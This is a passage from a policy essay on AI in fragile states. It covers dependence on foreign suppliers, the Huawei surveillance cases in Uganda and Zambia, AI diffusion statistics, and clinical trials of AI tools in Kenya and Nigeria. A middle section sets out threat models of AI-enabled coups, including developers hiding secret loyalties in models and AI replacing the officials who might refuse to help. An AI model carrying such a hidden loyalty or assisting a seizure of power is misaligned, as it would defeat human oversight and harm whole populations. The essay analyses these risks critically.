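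A developer should still consider the weakest countries before it releases a model with open weights, especially because it cannot recall the copies afterwards. But open weights limit how long one company's caution can be effective. Bernardi and colleagues argue that restrictions on AI systems will become less effective as training costs fall and others deploy powerful models without safeguards. If a rival publishes an equivalent model six months later, the cautious developer has delayed access by only six months. That may be long enough to patch a bank's software or agree on a faster way to freeze accounts, but it is far too short to build a hospital system.

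## The case that dependence on foreign suppliers is the main danger

Supporters of the third position worry less about whether AI works in a weak state than about who controls it once the state can't manage without it. A ministry can choose a useful tool, train its staff and put every safeguard into the contract, and still be helpless if the supplier doubles the price or leaves.

Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that a few countries hold most of the chips, data and expertise, so countries across much of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania have to adopt systems built for somewhere else. The lead reinforces itself because the leading companies attract the best researchers and shape the rules. They cite an estimate that 42 percent of top AI researchers move abroad, and they call the result a form of technological colonialism.

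Small countries import most of their medicines and all of their airliners, and few people think this threatens their independence. Critics who call dependence on foreign AI suppliers the main danger therefore need to show that AI is harder to give up than other imports, and that somebody abroad can take advantage of this.

### How dependence forms

Dependence usually begins with an offer a poor government would be foolish to refuse. Suppliers and their home governments have good reasons to keep the initial price low. According to the World Bank, AI becomes cheaper to provide as more people use it, and each country that joins one supplier's system helps make that supplier's rules the global standard. More than 80 percent of the world's people live in developing countries. The United States has run a programme since 2025 to export complete packages of American hardware, software and services.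 China has promoted networks, undersea cables and data centres abroad since 2015 under its Digital Silk Road.

The customer then builds its work around the supplier. Officials store records in the supplier's formats, programmers write for its interface, and staff learn its tools. Each decision is sensible, but together they make leaving expensive. Suppose a ministry pays $1 million a year, a rival offers the same service at the same price, and moving would cost $3 million. The supplier could raise its charges by almost $3 million in total before the ministry would save money by leaving.

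Next, the ministry loses its alternative as the clerks who kept the paper register retire and the local firm that maintained the old database closes. In a rich country, the ministry could still hire consultants to rebuild the system. A weak state may have neither the money nor the people to do that, so it can't leave its supplier. It may not even know what to ask for, since officials sometimes rely on the companies they regulate to explain the technology.

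Once a country depends on foreign AI, people abroad can decide the price, the permitted uses and whether the service continues. Some suppliers already refuse to serve whole countries. Often, foreign powers can influence a country's policy without making a threat. The World Bank gives the example of genetically modified crops, on which Europe and the United States disagreed. Countries with closer ties to the European Union tended to ratify the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safety of such organisms, early, while those closer to the United States ratified it late or not at all.

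With most foreign investment, the host government gains bargaining power over time. Once a company has built a mine or a data centre, it can't take it home, so the government can raise taxes. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. With a frontier model that runs on servers abroad, the supplier gains the bargaining power instead, because it has invested almost nothing in a country that has invested a great deal in using its model.

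Some governments hope to bargain with their minerals or their data instead. The Bank doubts either will be enough. A country gains little leverage from ore it cannot process, and data in poor countries tend to be scattered among agencies, informal systems and many small languages.

### What happened in Uganda and Zambia

The best-documented case of this process is the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei's supply of surveillance technology to Uganda, which Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019) investigated for the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2014 Huawei gave Uganda 20 surveillance cameras worth $750,000. The next year it became the government's only partner for information and communications technology. In 2018 President Yoweri Museveni signed a $126 million contract with Huawei after a secret tender between two Chinese bidders. A $104 million loan from Standard Chartered, a British bank,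 covered most of the cost, and Uganda would presumably still owe that money if it stopped using the system.

By then the police also depended on Huawei's staff. Ugandan security officials said that in late 2018 a six-man unit spent days trying to break into the messages of Bobi Wine, a pop star who had become an opposition leader. When it failed, it asked Huawei technicians working in the same offices, who got in within two days. Police then broke up a planned rally and arrested dozens of people. In Zambia, officials said that Huawei employees made up about half of the 40 staff at a government data centre and helped the police find opposition bloggers.

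Huawei denied all this in a letter to the newspaper, Klein reports in *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*. Both governments also denied it, according to DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019). The newspaper's account rests largely on unnamed officials, although the reporters also saw internal police documents and screenshots of Wine's messages. The Zambian denial is hard to believe because the country's ruling party had already announced on Facebook that the police had tracked the bloggers with help from Huawei's experts, and its spokesman told the reporters that the telecoms regulator worked with Huawei against "fake news".

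The evidence for the early stages of dependence is good. But Parkinson and colleagues found no evidence that the Chinese government spied through Huawei in Africa, or that Huawei's executives in China knew of these operations. Local rulers gave the orders, and foreign technicians carried them out. Uganda and Zambia had become dependent, and this harmed their governments' domestic opponents, but nobody abroad is known to have used that dependence against the governments themselves.

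The case is also an imperfect guide to AI in fragile states. Neither country was on the World Bank's last list of such states. The technicians broke into the phones with ordinary spyware made by another company, though Uganda was also preparing to link more than 5,000 cameras with facial recognition to a new police hub.

### Will AI-enabled coups come first in dependent countries?

Some people concerned with AI safety go much further. They predict that the first coups carried out with the help of advanced AI will happen in countries that use frontier models without producing them. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

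1. A country comes to rely on foreign models in its economy, its media and its armed forces, and can't reverse this.
2. The laws and company policies that restrain those models mainly protect people in the developer's own country.
3. A foreign government or company wants something from the dependent country, such as minerals, market access or political support.
4. It uses the models to take power there, or helps a local group to do so in exchange for what it wants.
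5. Once the methods have worked abroad, somebody uses them in the developers' own countries.

They support the second step by citing Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over mass surveillance, in which the company insisted on protection for Americans but not for foreigners. This is a fair point about whom American safeguards are written for, but it doesn't show that the company would let its models help a coup abroad.

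Besides Huawei, their main precedent is United Fruit, an American company that owned large plantations in Guatemala and controlled its main railway and Atlantic port. In the early 1950s President Jacobo Árbenz redistributed some of the company's unused land. The company lobbied Washington, and in 1954 the CIA organised the coup that removed him. (People often connect the phrase "banana republic" with this coup, but the writer O. Henry had coined it fifty years earlier for an invented country modelled on Honduras.)

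Guatemala shows that a foreign company's holdings can help bring down a government. But United Fruit also needed the CIA, a force of armed exiles and a Guatemalan army unwilling to fight for its president. Historians still disagree about how much the company's interests mattered compared with Washington's fear of communism. The precedent supports the third step well but provides little evidence about the fourth, because control of the railway didn't by itself give anyone control of the state.

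The Huawei case does not fit the fifth step well. That step predicts that methods move from the customer's country to the supplier's, but Chinese officials showed the Ugandan police China's own surveillance system in Beijing before Uganda bought its version.

#### The general theory of AI-enabled coups

In the more general theory, the danger is closer to the developers. On this view, the people most likely to try to seize power are the leaders of frontier AI companies, heads of state and senior officers, and even an established democracy could fall. Anyone trying to seize power today needs help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. AI that is better than the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design could do much of these people's work. A leader could make such systems loyal to himself, a developer could hide a secret loyalty in them, or a few people could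 keep the most dangerous capabilities for themselves.

In both theories, AI removes people who might have said no, but the theories differ on where this will happen first. Rich countries will automate their armies and ministries sooner, so a plotter there would need fewer people to cooperate. But a plotter meets less resistance in poor countries, where courts, parliaments and newspapers are weaker. The prediction that coups will start in poor countries therefore depends on weak institutions mattering more than early automation.

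Dependence on foreign suppliers probably doesn't pose the main danger at present. Low-income countries still use frontier models very little, so few of their governments can depend on them for anything vital. Some armies in poorer countries, including those of Ethiopia and Mali, have bought Turkish Bayraktar drones (Tombe and Kilungu, *Priorities for Africa*, 2026), but these are only partly autonomous. Soldiers still have to hold the airport, the barracks and the television station, and they can change sides.

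Anyone who wants to seize power in a fragile state also has cheaper methods, such as bribing a few officers, hiring mercenaries or asking a friendly government for troops. Soldiers have taken power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon since 2020, and none of these coups is known to have needed AI. Where a few hundred men can already overthrow a government, using AI to reduce the number needed doesn't change very much.

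AI would help more with the work that comes after a coup. A new ruler has to find out who is plotting against him, and weak states are short of people who can do this. The Ugandan case suggests that imported expertise can quickly make up for this shortage. But it doesn't make a ruler safe. Edgar Lungu, Zambia's president at the time, lost the 2021 election and left office.

Hacking is another route to a coup, and it doesn't require an automated army. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a 2026 essay, predicts that rival developers, and eventually open models, will match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. A small group could then disable important digital infrastructure at the right moment and take power with less force. This is more plausible in a fragile state, because few such states have a team that could restore the systems. However, many people can obtain this capability, and a country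 could suffer such an attack without depending on any AI supplier, so the danger is a better argument for stronger cyber defences than for technological independence.

The prediction that AI-enabled coups will come first in dependent countries is therefore weak for now. It would be stronger if a poor state put foreign AI in charge of its army's pay, communications and targeting, because whoever controlled those systems could paralyse units that stayed loyal to the government.

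### Four ways to reduce dependence

The most ambitious remedy is to build a national model. Okolo and Raji cite a projection that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, which is more than the governments of some small fragile states spend in a year. Smaller models for local languages are affordable, but outsiders often fund them. Tombe and Kilungu report that Google funds a project to extend AI to more than 40 African languages, which may do a lot of good but doesn't end dependence on Google.

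Several countries could instead share a regional data centre. Africa has only 2 percent of the world's data centres. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, calls for affordable computing power, but Tombe and Kilungu report that the UN hasn't set up any mechanism to provide it. A shared centre would also most likely be built in one of the region's more stable countries. South Sudan, for example, might then depend on Kenya as well as on the foreign company that made the chips. That could still be an improvement, since Kenya is a neighbour with its own reasons to keep South Sudan stable.

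Open-weight models are the quickest way to reduce a supplier's power, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a ministry already has. The ministry still needs somewhere to run the model, and the World Bank points out that this means either a domestic data centre built on foreign chips or a commercial cloud, often a foreign one. Open weights also remove a restraint on the government. A foreign company can refuse to serve a police force that tracks journalists, but it cannot stop the police from using a model on their own computers.

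Finally, poor countries could seek more influence over the rules. Eight of the 40 members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI are African, but the panel assesses evidence and doesn't write binding rules. The African Union's AI strategy isn't binding either. Okolo and Raji list 13 African countries that had national strategies or draft policies by July 2025, and only two, Ethiopia and Nigeria, were on the World Bank's last list of fragile states. More seats for Africa may therefore do little for its weakest states. Tombe and Kilungu want African governments to have a larger role but don't think global rules can work without strong institutions at home.

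### Sovereignty or interchangeable suppliers

The World Bank accepts that dependence is a problem but calls the pursuit of "AI sovereignty" a potential development trap. It first objects that sovereignty often fails to deliver the independence it promises. Records stored at home may still be subject to foreign law if a foreign company runs the servers. Pursuing sovereignty also carries political risks. Residents have protested against data centres in Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico, and a government that has staked its reputation on a national data centre can't move it to another country as a private company could.

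The Bank's third objection is that countries building their own systems lose the savings that come from a large market. Each country that does so makes building more expensive for the others, and the money comes out of health and education. Small countries suffer most, and all the countries still buy parts from the big foreign companies.

The Bank's alternative is interchangeable suppliers. In the earlier example, if the ministry cut its cost of switching suppliers from $3 million to $100,000, its current supplier could barely raise the price. India's UPI, the shared payment network that Gill cites as a model, carried about 70 percent of the country's digital payments by volume in the 2023–24 financial year. But India has a strong central bank and many engineers, so its success doesn't show that a fragile state could do the same.

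For most weak states the Bank's advice is still better than sovereignty, because it costs less and deals directly with the step at which customers get trapped. But using three American suppliers protects a ministry only against one company's bankruptcy, not against American sanctions, which could remove all three on the same day. Mixing American and Chinese suppliers would reduce that risk, but the ministry would then have to manage systems that fit together badly and laws that conflict. The ministry also needs people who can make the switch. A donor could pay for a yearly exercise in which the ministry runs its payroll on the second supplier's system for a week, and this would probably give it more independence than a national data centre would.

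However, the ability to switch suppliers protects governments, including those that threaten their own people. Uganda's security services had already used Anglo-German surveillance software and Israeli trainers. When their officers could not get into Bobi Wine's messages with the spyware they had, they turned to Huawei's technicians, who could.

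## Whether AI will spread and deepen faster than earlier technologies did

How soon poor countries come to rely on AI depends on the adoption lag and the intensity of use, which economists measure separately. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Intensity of use is how widely and deeply people use the technology once it arrives. A country with one telephone exchange in its capital has adopted the telephone, even if almost nobody in the country can make a call.

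Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in human history because more than 1.2 billion people had used it in less than three years. AI may well have reached people faster than earlier technologies did, but poor countries have fallen further behind rich ones over the past two hundred years even though new technologies kept reaching them sooner.

### Why incomes diverged although technologies arrived sooner

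Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

For most countries nobody recorded when the first telephone arrived, so the method works it out from later data. Use of a technology grows fast at first and then slows, so a country whose growth is still slowing sharply probably got the technology recently. In simplified form, the equation is:

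log of use = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so the bracket contains the number of years since the technology arrived. Ten years after arrival, the logarithm in the last term rises by about 0.1 a year, but after fifty years it rises by only 0.02. Economists estimate D from how the curve flattens. A longer lag shifts the whole curve to the right, while a smaller value of a lowers it permanently, so they infer intensity of use from the curve's height.

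Comin and Mestieri (2018) used both measures in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* to explain why the gap between rich and poor countries grew. They had data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. They fitted the curves for the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, then applied the resulting shape to the other countries. They also adjusted for income, since richer countries buy more of most things.

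Technologies took an average of 42 years to reach a country after their invention, and this lag shrank fastest in the countries where it had been longest. But non-Western countries used a technology only about 47 percent as intensively as Western ones on average, and the gap was wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. Western countries were 1.9 times as rich as the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times as rich in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put the trends in lag and intensity into a model of economic growth, it reproduced about 75 percent of that increase. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains it in the twentieth.

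This weakens the case that the fast arrival of AI will make poor countries richer, but it doesn't prove that weak institutions were the cause. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why poor countries used technologies less, though they mention possible causes such as missing roads, scarce credit and interest groups that lobby against a technology. Supporters of building institutions first would need further evidence to choose among these causes.

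Their finding is compatible with an earlier one that seems to contradict it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries converge in their use of a typical technology by about 4 percent a year, which would close half the gap in 17 years. But poor countries can catch up on each technology while every new one opens a wider gap than the last.

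Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the data to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. The table gives some of their average lags. The last column shows their estimates of intensity, converted to percentages of the level in rich countries.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Relative intensity |
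|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The internet, the closest precedent for AI, arrived about eight times faster than electricity, but the gap in intensity is about the same for both. Intensity percentages based on averages are probably too high, since the averages appear to include the rich countries themselves. Across all technologies, the averages imply an intensity of 53 percent, but a regression that separates out the developing countries gives 44 percent.

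Fink and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that developing countries are catching up in the use of technologies invented after 1990. However, those technologies are 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and the data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, even people without a phone. The finding is therefore encouraging about coverage, but it is weak evidence that use is catching up.

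None of these studies reports fragile countries separately, and data on them are sparse. The 2026 study covers an average of only 12 technologies per African country and does not include South Sudan.

### Why web traffic can't be compared with steam engines

The World Bank gives adoption lags of about 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 20 for the internet. Fink and colleagues give 49 years for electricity and 6 for the internet. The figures differ because such estimates depend heavily on which countries they cover and what counts as arrival, but both sets show that lags have fallen a great deal.

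ChatGPT spread much faster than even the internet did. According to Fink and colleagues, the US share of ChatGPT's traffic fell from more than 70 percent at launch to about 25 percent a month later.

This comparison uses a much lower threshold for the adoption of AI than for steam. Historians of technology measure steam shipping by the tonnage of the ships and electricity by the kilowatt-hours produced. Somebody had to buy each steam engine, fuel it, repair it and find enough work to pay for it, so a country with a lot of steam power had already changed how it produced things. A visit to a website costs almost nothing and need not change how anything is produced, but one question from one student in Khartoum is enough to put Sudan in the data.

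Traffic is also a noisy measure in small countries. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that an earlier World Bank ranking by ChatGPT visits per internet user put Brunei, Suriname and St. Kitts and Nevis at the top, probably because of a few heavy users. A fairer equivalent of the kilowatt-hour would be the amount of AI processing that a country's firms and offices pay for.

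Even on the lenient measure, the poorest countries are far behind. The World Bank reports that low-income countries account for less than one percent of ChatGPT use. Their use per person is therefore at most about an eighth of the world average.

### Phones could bypass the state, but power grids could not

Some technologies spread in weak states because they need little from the government. After Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, private companies built mobile networks without a regulator or a state telephone monopoly. A company could put up a mast, run it on a diesel generator and pay guards to protect it. Customers bought credit in advance, so companies didn't need courts to collect unpaid bills. The same networks later carried mobile money. But without a state, nobody could force the companies to connect their networks, and for years many Somalis needed several SIM cards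 to reach everyone they knew.

A national power grid is much harder to build this way. Its owner needs rights over long strips of land, protection against theft, and decades of paid bills to recover the cost of a power station. When the state can't provide these things, people buy electricity from small private generators, as many Lebanese do, and pay far more for it.

Chatbots can spread quickly, as mobile phones did, because the servers that use most of the electricity are abroad and the user needs only enough to charge a phone. (A country that wants to host the servers itself, as Kenya does with a planned data centre, has to power them too.) Deeper use can take longer, as it did with electricity, because a hospital that wants AI in every consultation needs power all day, a steady connection and usable patient records.

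Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that in the Global South, 88.9 percent of people have electricity, 65.7 percent use the internet, 48.2 percent have basic digital skills and 15.4 percent use generative AI. In the Global North, the shares are 98.1, 90.1, 70.1 and 27.5 percent. Among people with digital skills, about 32 percent use AI in the South and 39 percent in the North, so most of the gap in AI use appears at the earlier stages of electricity, internet use and digital skills.

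These averages include China and India, and many fragile countries are much worse off. Data in Misra and colleagues imply that only about 14 percent of people in Chad and 17 percent in Afghanistan were online. Electricity figures can also overstate access, because a home with four hours of power a day still counts as connected. AI's other complements, such as good data and working institutions, matter more for a business than for someone using a chatbot on a phone.

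### How Microsoft estimates AI use

Microsoft's estimates are the main source of country-by-country figures on AI use. Misra and colleagues, who work at the company, calculate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI by multiplying three numbers:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × access to computers × adjustment for phones

The first number comes from Windows computers whose owners let Microsoft collect data on how they use them. Misra and colleagues keep only people with at least 90 minutes of use a month and count how many visit services such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. For the second number, they scale this down because many people have no computer. For the third, they scale it up using the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country, then subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both.

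Suppose 20 percent of a poor country's Windows users visit AI services, its score for computer access is 0.1, and phones generate three times as much web traffic as computers. The estimate is then that 2 percent of people use AI on computers and 6 percent on phones, or just under 8 percent in total after the subtraction. These inputs are invented, but Microsoft's figures for the poorest countries are similar in size.

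The method has two weaknesses that matter most in fragile countries. First, it assumes that phone users take to AI as readily as computer users do, although people who own a computer in Chad are likely to be far richer and better educated than their neighbours. Second, the score for computer access can never fall below 0.1, a minimum that Misra and colleagues set to avoid unrealistically low results. In a country where only one person in fifty has a computer, this minimum could make the estimate about five times too high. The method can also underestimate AI use, because someone who uses a chatbot only inside a messaging app on a phone leaves no trace on a Windows computer.

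This may help explain why Microsoft and the World Bank disagree about the poorest countries. Microsoft puts AI use in most of them at between a third and a little over half of the world average, whereas the World Bank's figure for ChatGPT implies an eighth at most. Microsoft may be counting too many users. Both could also be right, because Microsoft counts people and the World Bank measures how much they use one product. In that case, AI users in poor countries use it much less often than users elsewhere, or use something other than ChatGPT.

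### Is the gap between North and South widening?

Microsoft reported in September that 18.8 percent of working-age people worldwide used AI in the second quarter of 2026, with rates of 28.8 percent in the North and 16.2 percent in the South, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The table compares these figures with those from earlier editions.

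| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio has hardly changed because use is growing at about the same rate in both. Comin and Mestieri measured intensity as a ratio, and by that measure the South is neither catching up nor falling behind. A year of data is too little to conclude more, and counting users doesn't measure differences in what they do with AI.

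### The figures for fragile countries

Microsoft has too little data to make separate estimates for many fragile countries, so it pools them with their neighbours and gives every country in the group the same number. The figures below are for the first quarter of 2026.

| Country | AI user share | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 27.3% | Own |
| Iraq | 12.5% | Own |
| Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Nigeria | 10.1% | Pooled with eight other West African countries |
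| Myanmar | 10.0% | Own |
| Ukraine | 9.4% | Own |
| Central African Republic, DR Congo | 8.7% | Pooled with Cameroon, Chad and Congo |
| Haiti | 8.5% | Own |
| Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan | 7.6% | Pooled with five other East African countries |
| Syria | 7.5% | Own |
| Afghanistan | 6.1% | Pooled with Tajikistan and Turkmenistan |

The pooled figures give almost no information about individual countries. Sudan was at war in early 2026 and Tanzania was at peace, but both are assigned the same pooled figure, so both show a rise of 0.8 points in their share. Yemen doesn't appear in Microsoft's table.

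Microsoft estimates that a larger share of people use AI in Lebanon than in Portugal or Japan, even though Lebanon's banks are insolvent and it has been at war. Most Lebanese are online and many are well educated, which seems to be enough for personal use. Ukraine's government has built AI into its public services, but the country's estimated share of users is lower than Libya's. If these estimates are roughly right, we can infer very little about what a state can do with AI from the number of people who use chatbots.

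Some writers have drawn conclusions that the figures don't support. One example is *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (Walsh and de Klerk Wolters, 2026), written for DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of police, armies and courts. It says that some low-income fragile countries, such as Myanmar and Niger, have higher rates of AI use than some wealthier countries. Its source is Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025.

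The claim holds for Myanmar, which has its own estimate of 9.1 percent. That is well above the 6.6 percent in both Sri Lanka and Armenia, which are richer. It is also above Russia's 8.0 percent, though Microsoft has limited data on Russia. The claim about Niger is unsupported because its 9.3 percent is the figure for the whole West African group. Nigeria has by far the most people in that group, so the figure may mostly reflect Nigerians.

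Walsh and de Klerk Wolters also say that about 70 percent of the world's AI users live in developing countries. This is consistent with Microsoft's figures, but the share is high mainly because most of the world's people live in those countries.

### DeepSeek in Africa

Many Africans use DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model with a free chatbot. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. It gives no single market share for the continent, but it puts DeepSeek's share at 89 percent in China and 43 percent in Russia.

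Microsoft explains this partly by price, since DeepSeek's chatbot requires no subscription or payment card. That should matter a lot where few people have a card that works abroad. But ChatGPT also has a free version, so price can't be the whole explanation. Microsoft adds that Chinese companies, including Huawei, promoted DeepSeek through African telecoms companies. It also describes open models as a tool of Chinese influence, though Microsoft itself sells a competing product.

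A free and capable service can raise use quickly. Misra and colleagues estimate that AI use in China rose from 8 to 20 percent within months of DeepSeek's launch in January 2025. Microsoft's later tables put the figure at about 16 percent, so the jump may have been smaller or shorter-lived than it first looked.

### From access to deep use

If 30 percent of a country's people are online and 35 percent of those use AI, then 10.5 percent of the population uses AI. Zambia is close to this, with 34 percent of internet users and 12 percent of the whole population using AI.

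Misra and colleagues conclude from such cases that the main obstacle is access rather than demand. They looked at the 15 countries with the lowest internet use among those with their own estimates. On average, 23 percent of people online there used AI, compared with 20 percent in the other countries. (For pooled countries the same calculation breaks down. It gives 66 percent for Uganda, because it divides a regional estimate by Uganda's own low internet use.)

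Misra and colleagues are probably right that access matters most at first, but connecting more people will add fewer AI users than the simple calculation suggests. The first people online in a poor country tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than those who follow. If internet use in the example doubled to 60 percent and the newcomers were half as likely to use AI, AI use would rise by only half, from 10.5 to about 15.8 percent. Misra and colleagues accept that newcomers may have weaker digital skills, and recommend training as well as cables and masts.

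Microsoft's data don't show how deeply people use AI, because Microsoft counts someone who once asked a chatbot for a recipe the same as an accountant who uses it all day. If one user in five uses AI for tasks beyond search and writing, such as programming, analysing a firm's accounts or checking a diagnosis, those users make up 2.1 percent of the population in the first version of the example. The one in five is a guess, and the actual share can't be calculated from Microsoft's data.

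AI may deepen faster than the internet did, for two reasons. It can supply some of the skills that earlier technologies required, since a shopkeeper who can't use a spreadsheet can describe the problem aloud. It also improves without any local investment. In South Korea, AI use rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later, and Microsoft attributes much of the increase to models becoming far better at Korean. But South Korea also had new government policies and a craze for AI-generated cartoons, so it isn't clear how much the language improvements contributed. Speakers of Hausa or Dari might benefit from similar improvements, though almost everyone in South Korea already had a fast internet connection.

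The best evidence of deep use comes from software. In early 2026, programmers uploaded 78 percent more code changes to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, than a year earlier, and Microsoft credits AI tools for much of the increase. Programmers already have computers and reliable power, and their work is entirely digital. A clinic with paper files has none of these advantages, and a better model won't digitise its records or provide reliable power.

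The historical record supports the prediction that AI will reach fragile countries quickly, but not that they will soon use it as deeply as rich countries do. Judging by the internet, their use will probably remain at half the intensity of rich countries' use or less for many years, unless AI proves unusually good at making up for missing skills. Governments and donors could test this cheaply by asking a few hundred users in each country what they did with AI in the past week and whether their employer had changed anything because of it.

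## Whether AI improves health care, teaching and aid where the state is weak

Deep use of AI is worthwhile only if it makes patients healthier, helps pupils learn more or gets aid to the right people. The best way to find out is a field trial, in which researchers give an AI service to some clinics, schools or households and compare them with similar ones that go without. Trials in poorer countries have had mixed results. Most of the countries studied were fairly stable, and the best-known trials all relied on things that fragile states often lack.

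### How much research measures effects

The World Bank reports that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effects on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. The figure comes from a March 2026 search of more than 280,000 papers, which found 9,762 studies of AI-based health interventions. Just 57 of these tested a tool for frontline care with real staff and patients in a poor setting, and only 17 of the 57 measured causal effects on patients, care or costs.

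The search excluded rich settings, so a rigorous trial in a well-equipped German hospital doesn't count towards the 17, and the 99.8 percent figure isn't the share of all research that ignores patients. But most of the 57 studies that took a tool to real patients in poor places didn't measure whether it did any good. A health minister in a fragile country therefore has 17 studies to go on, for all diseases and kinds of tool combined.

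### Better notes, but not clearly healthier patients

The most thoroughly tested AI medical assistant is AI Consult, which belongs to Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red alert but can ignore the advice.

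*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians read a selection of the notes and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. Staff of Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result, wrote the study. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

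Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a later, stricter trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care or suffered harm, for example from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other.

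The raw percentages were slightly better in the group without AI, but the two groups were spread differently across clinics and officers. After adjusting for this, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so the result makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

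Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's notes. The University of Birmingham reported this result under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The model cost four cents per patient, less than the drop of about 15 cents in antibiotic spending, but the four cents exclude the cost of building and maintaining the system.

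#### What the notes leave out

Better notes may fail to make patients healthier because most patients at such clinics recover anyway, or because clinicians ignore good advice. At Penda, experts judged 92 percent of a sample of red alerts to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only a fifth of them. The notes may also improve more than the care does.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) examined this last possibility with 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria, in early 2025. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, a language model commented on it, and the worker revised it. A physician then examined the same patient separately, provided treatment, and later graded both versions of the worker's plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also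 offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections. No patient was treated on the model's advice, so the study measures the quality of the plans rather than patients' health outcomes.

In 95 percent of visits, the health workers said the tool helped them provide better care, and they changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. But the physicians found errors in 64 percent of the original plans and in about one percentage point fewer of the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from about 38 to 36 percent.

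Academic doctors who read the notes of 59 selected patients judged that the tool reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points, while the physicians who had met the same patients found no significant improvement. The academics may have been better at judging long-term risks such as high blood pressure. But the physicians knew things about the patients that weren't in the notes. Studies that grade notes alone, such as the first Penda study, may therefore make AI look more useful than it is.

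The effect on testing was mixed. With the tool's advice, workers ordered malaria tests for 50 percent of eligible patients instead of 54 percent, and nearly all the tests they dropped would have been negative. They also planned 27 more anaemia tests, which would have found one case, and 15 more urine tests, which would also have found one. The extra tests cost about 50 cents each and might be worth paying for in a city clinic, but a rural clinic that gets a small box of kits every few months would have fewer left for patients who needed them more.

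#### Would worse clinics benefit more?

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's high standards left little room for improvement, and that the same tool might help more in less well-run clinics. If so, fragile countries could gain more than Kenya did. The Kano study is evidence against this. The health workers' plans had many errors, but the tool corrected few of them. The model made an average of nearly four suggestions per patient. About half would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and a third would have taken it further away. The workers followed a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones.

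Newer models should give better advice, since they are far more capable than the models used in both trials. But a model still can't use information that the health worker failed to ask for, notice or write down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's description of each patient's symptoms, its suggestions improved only a little. Recording the whole consultation might help more, but in a Rwandan study that the World Bank describes, nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

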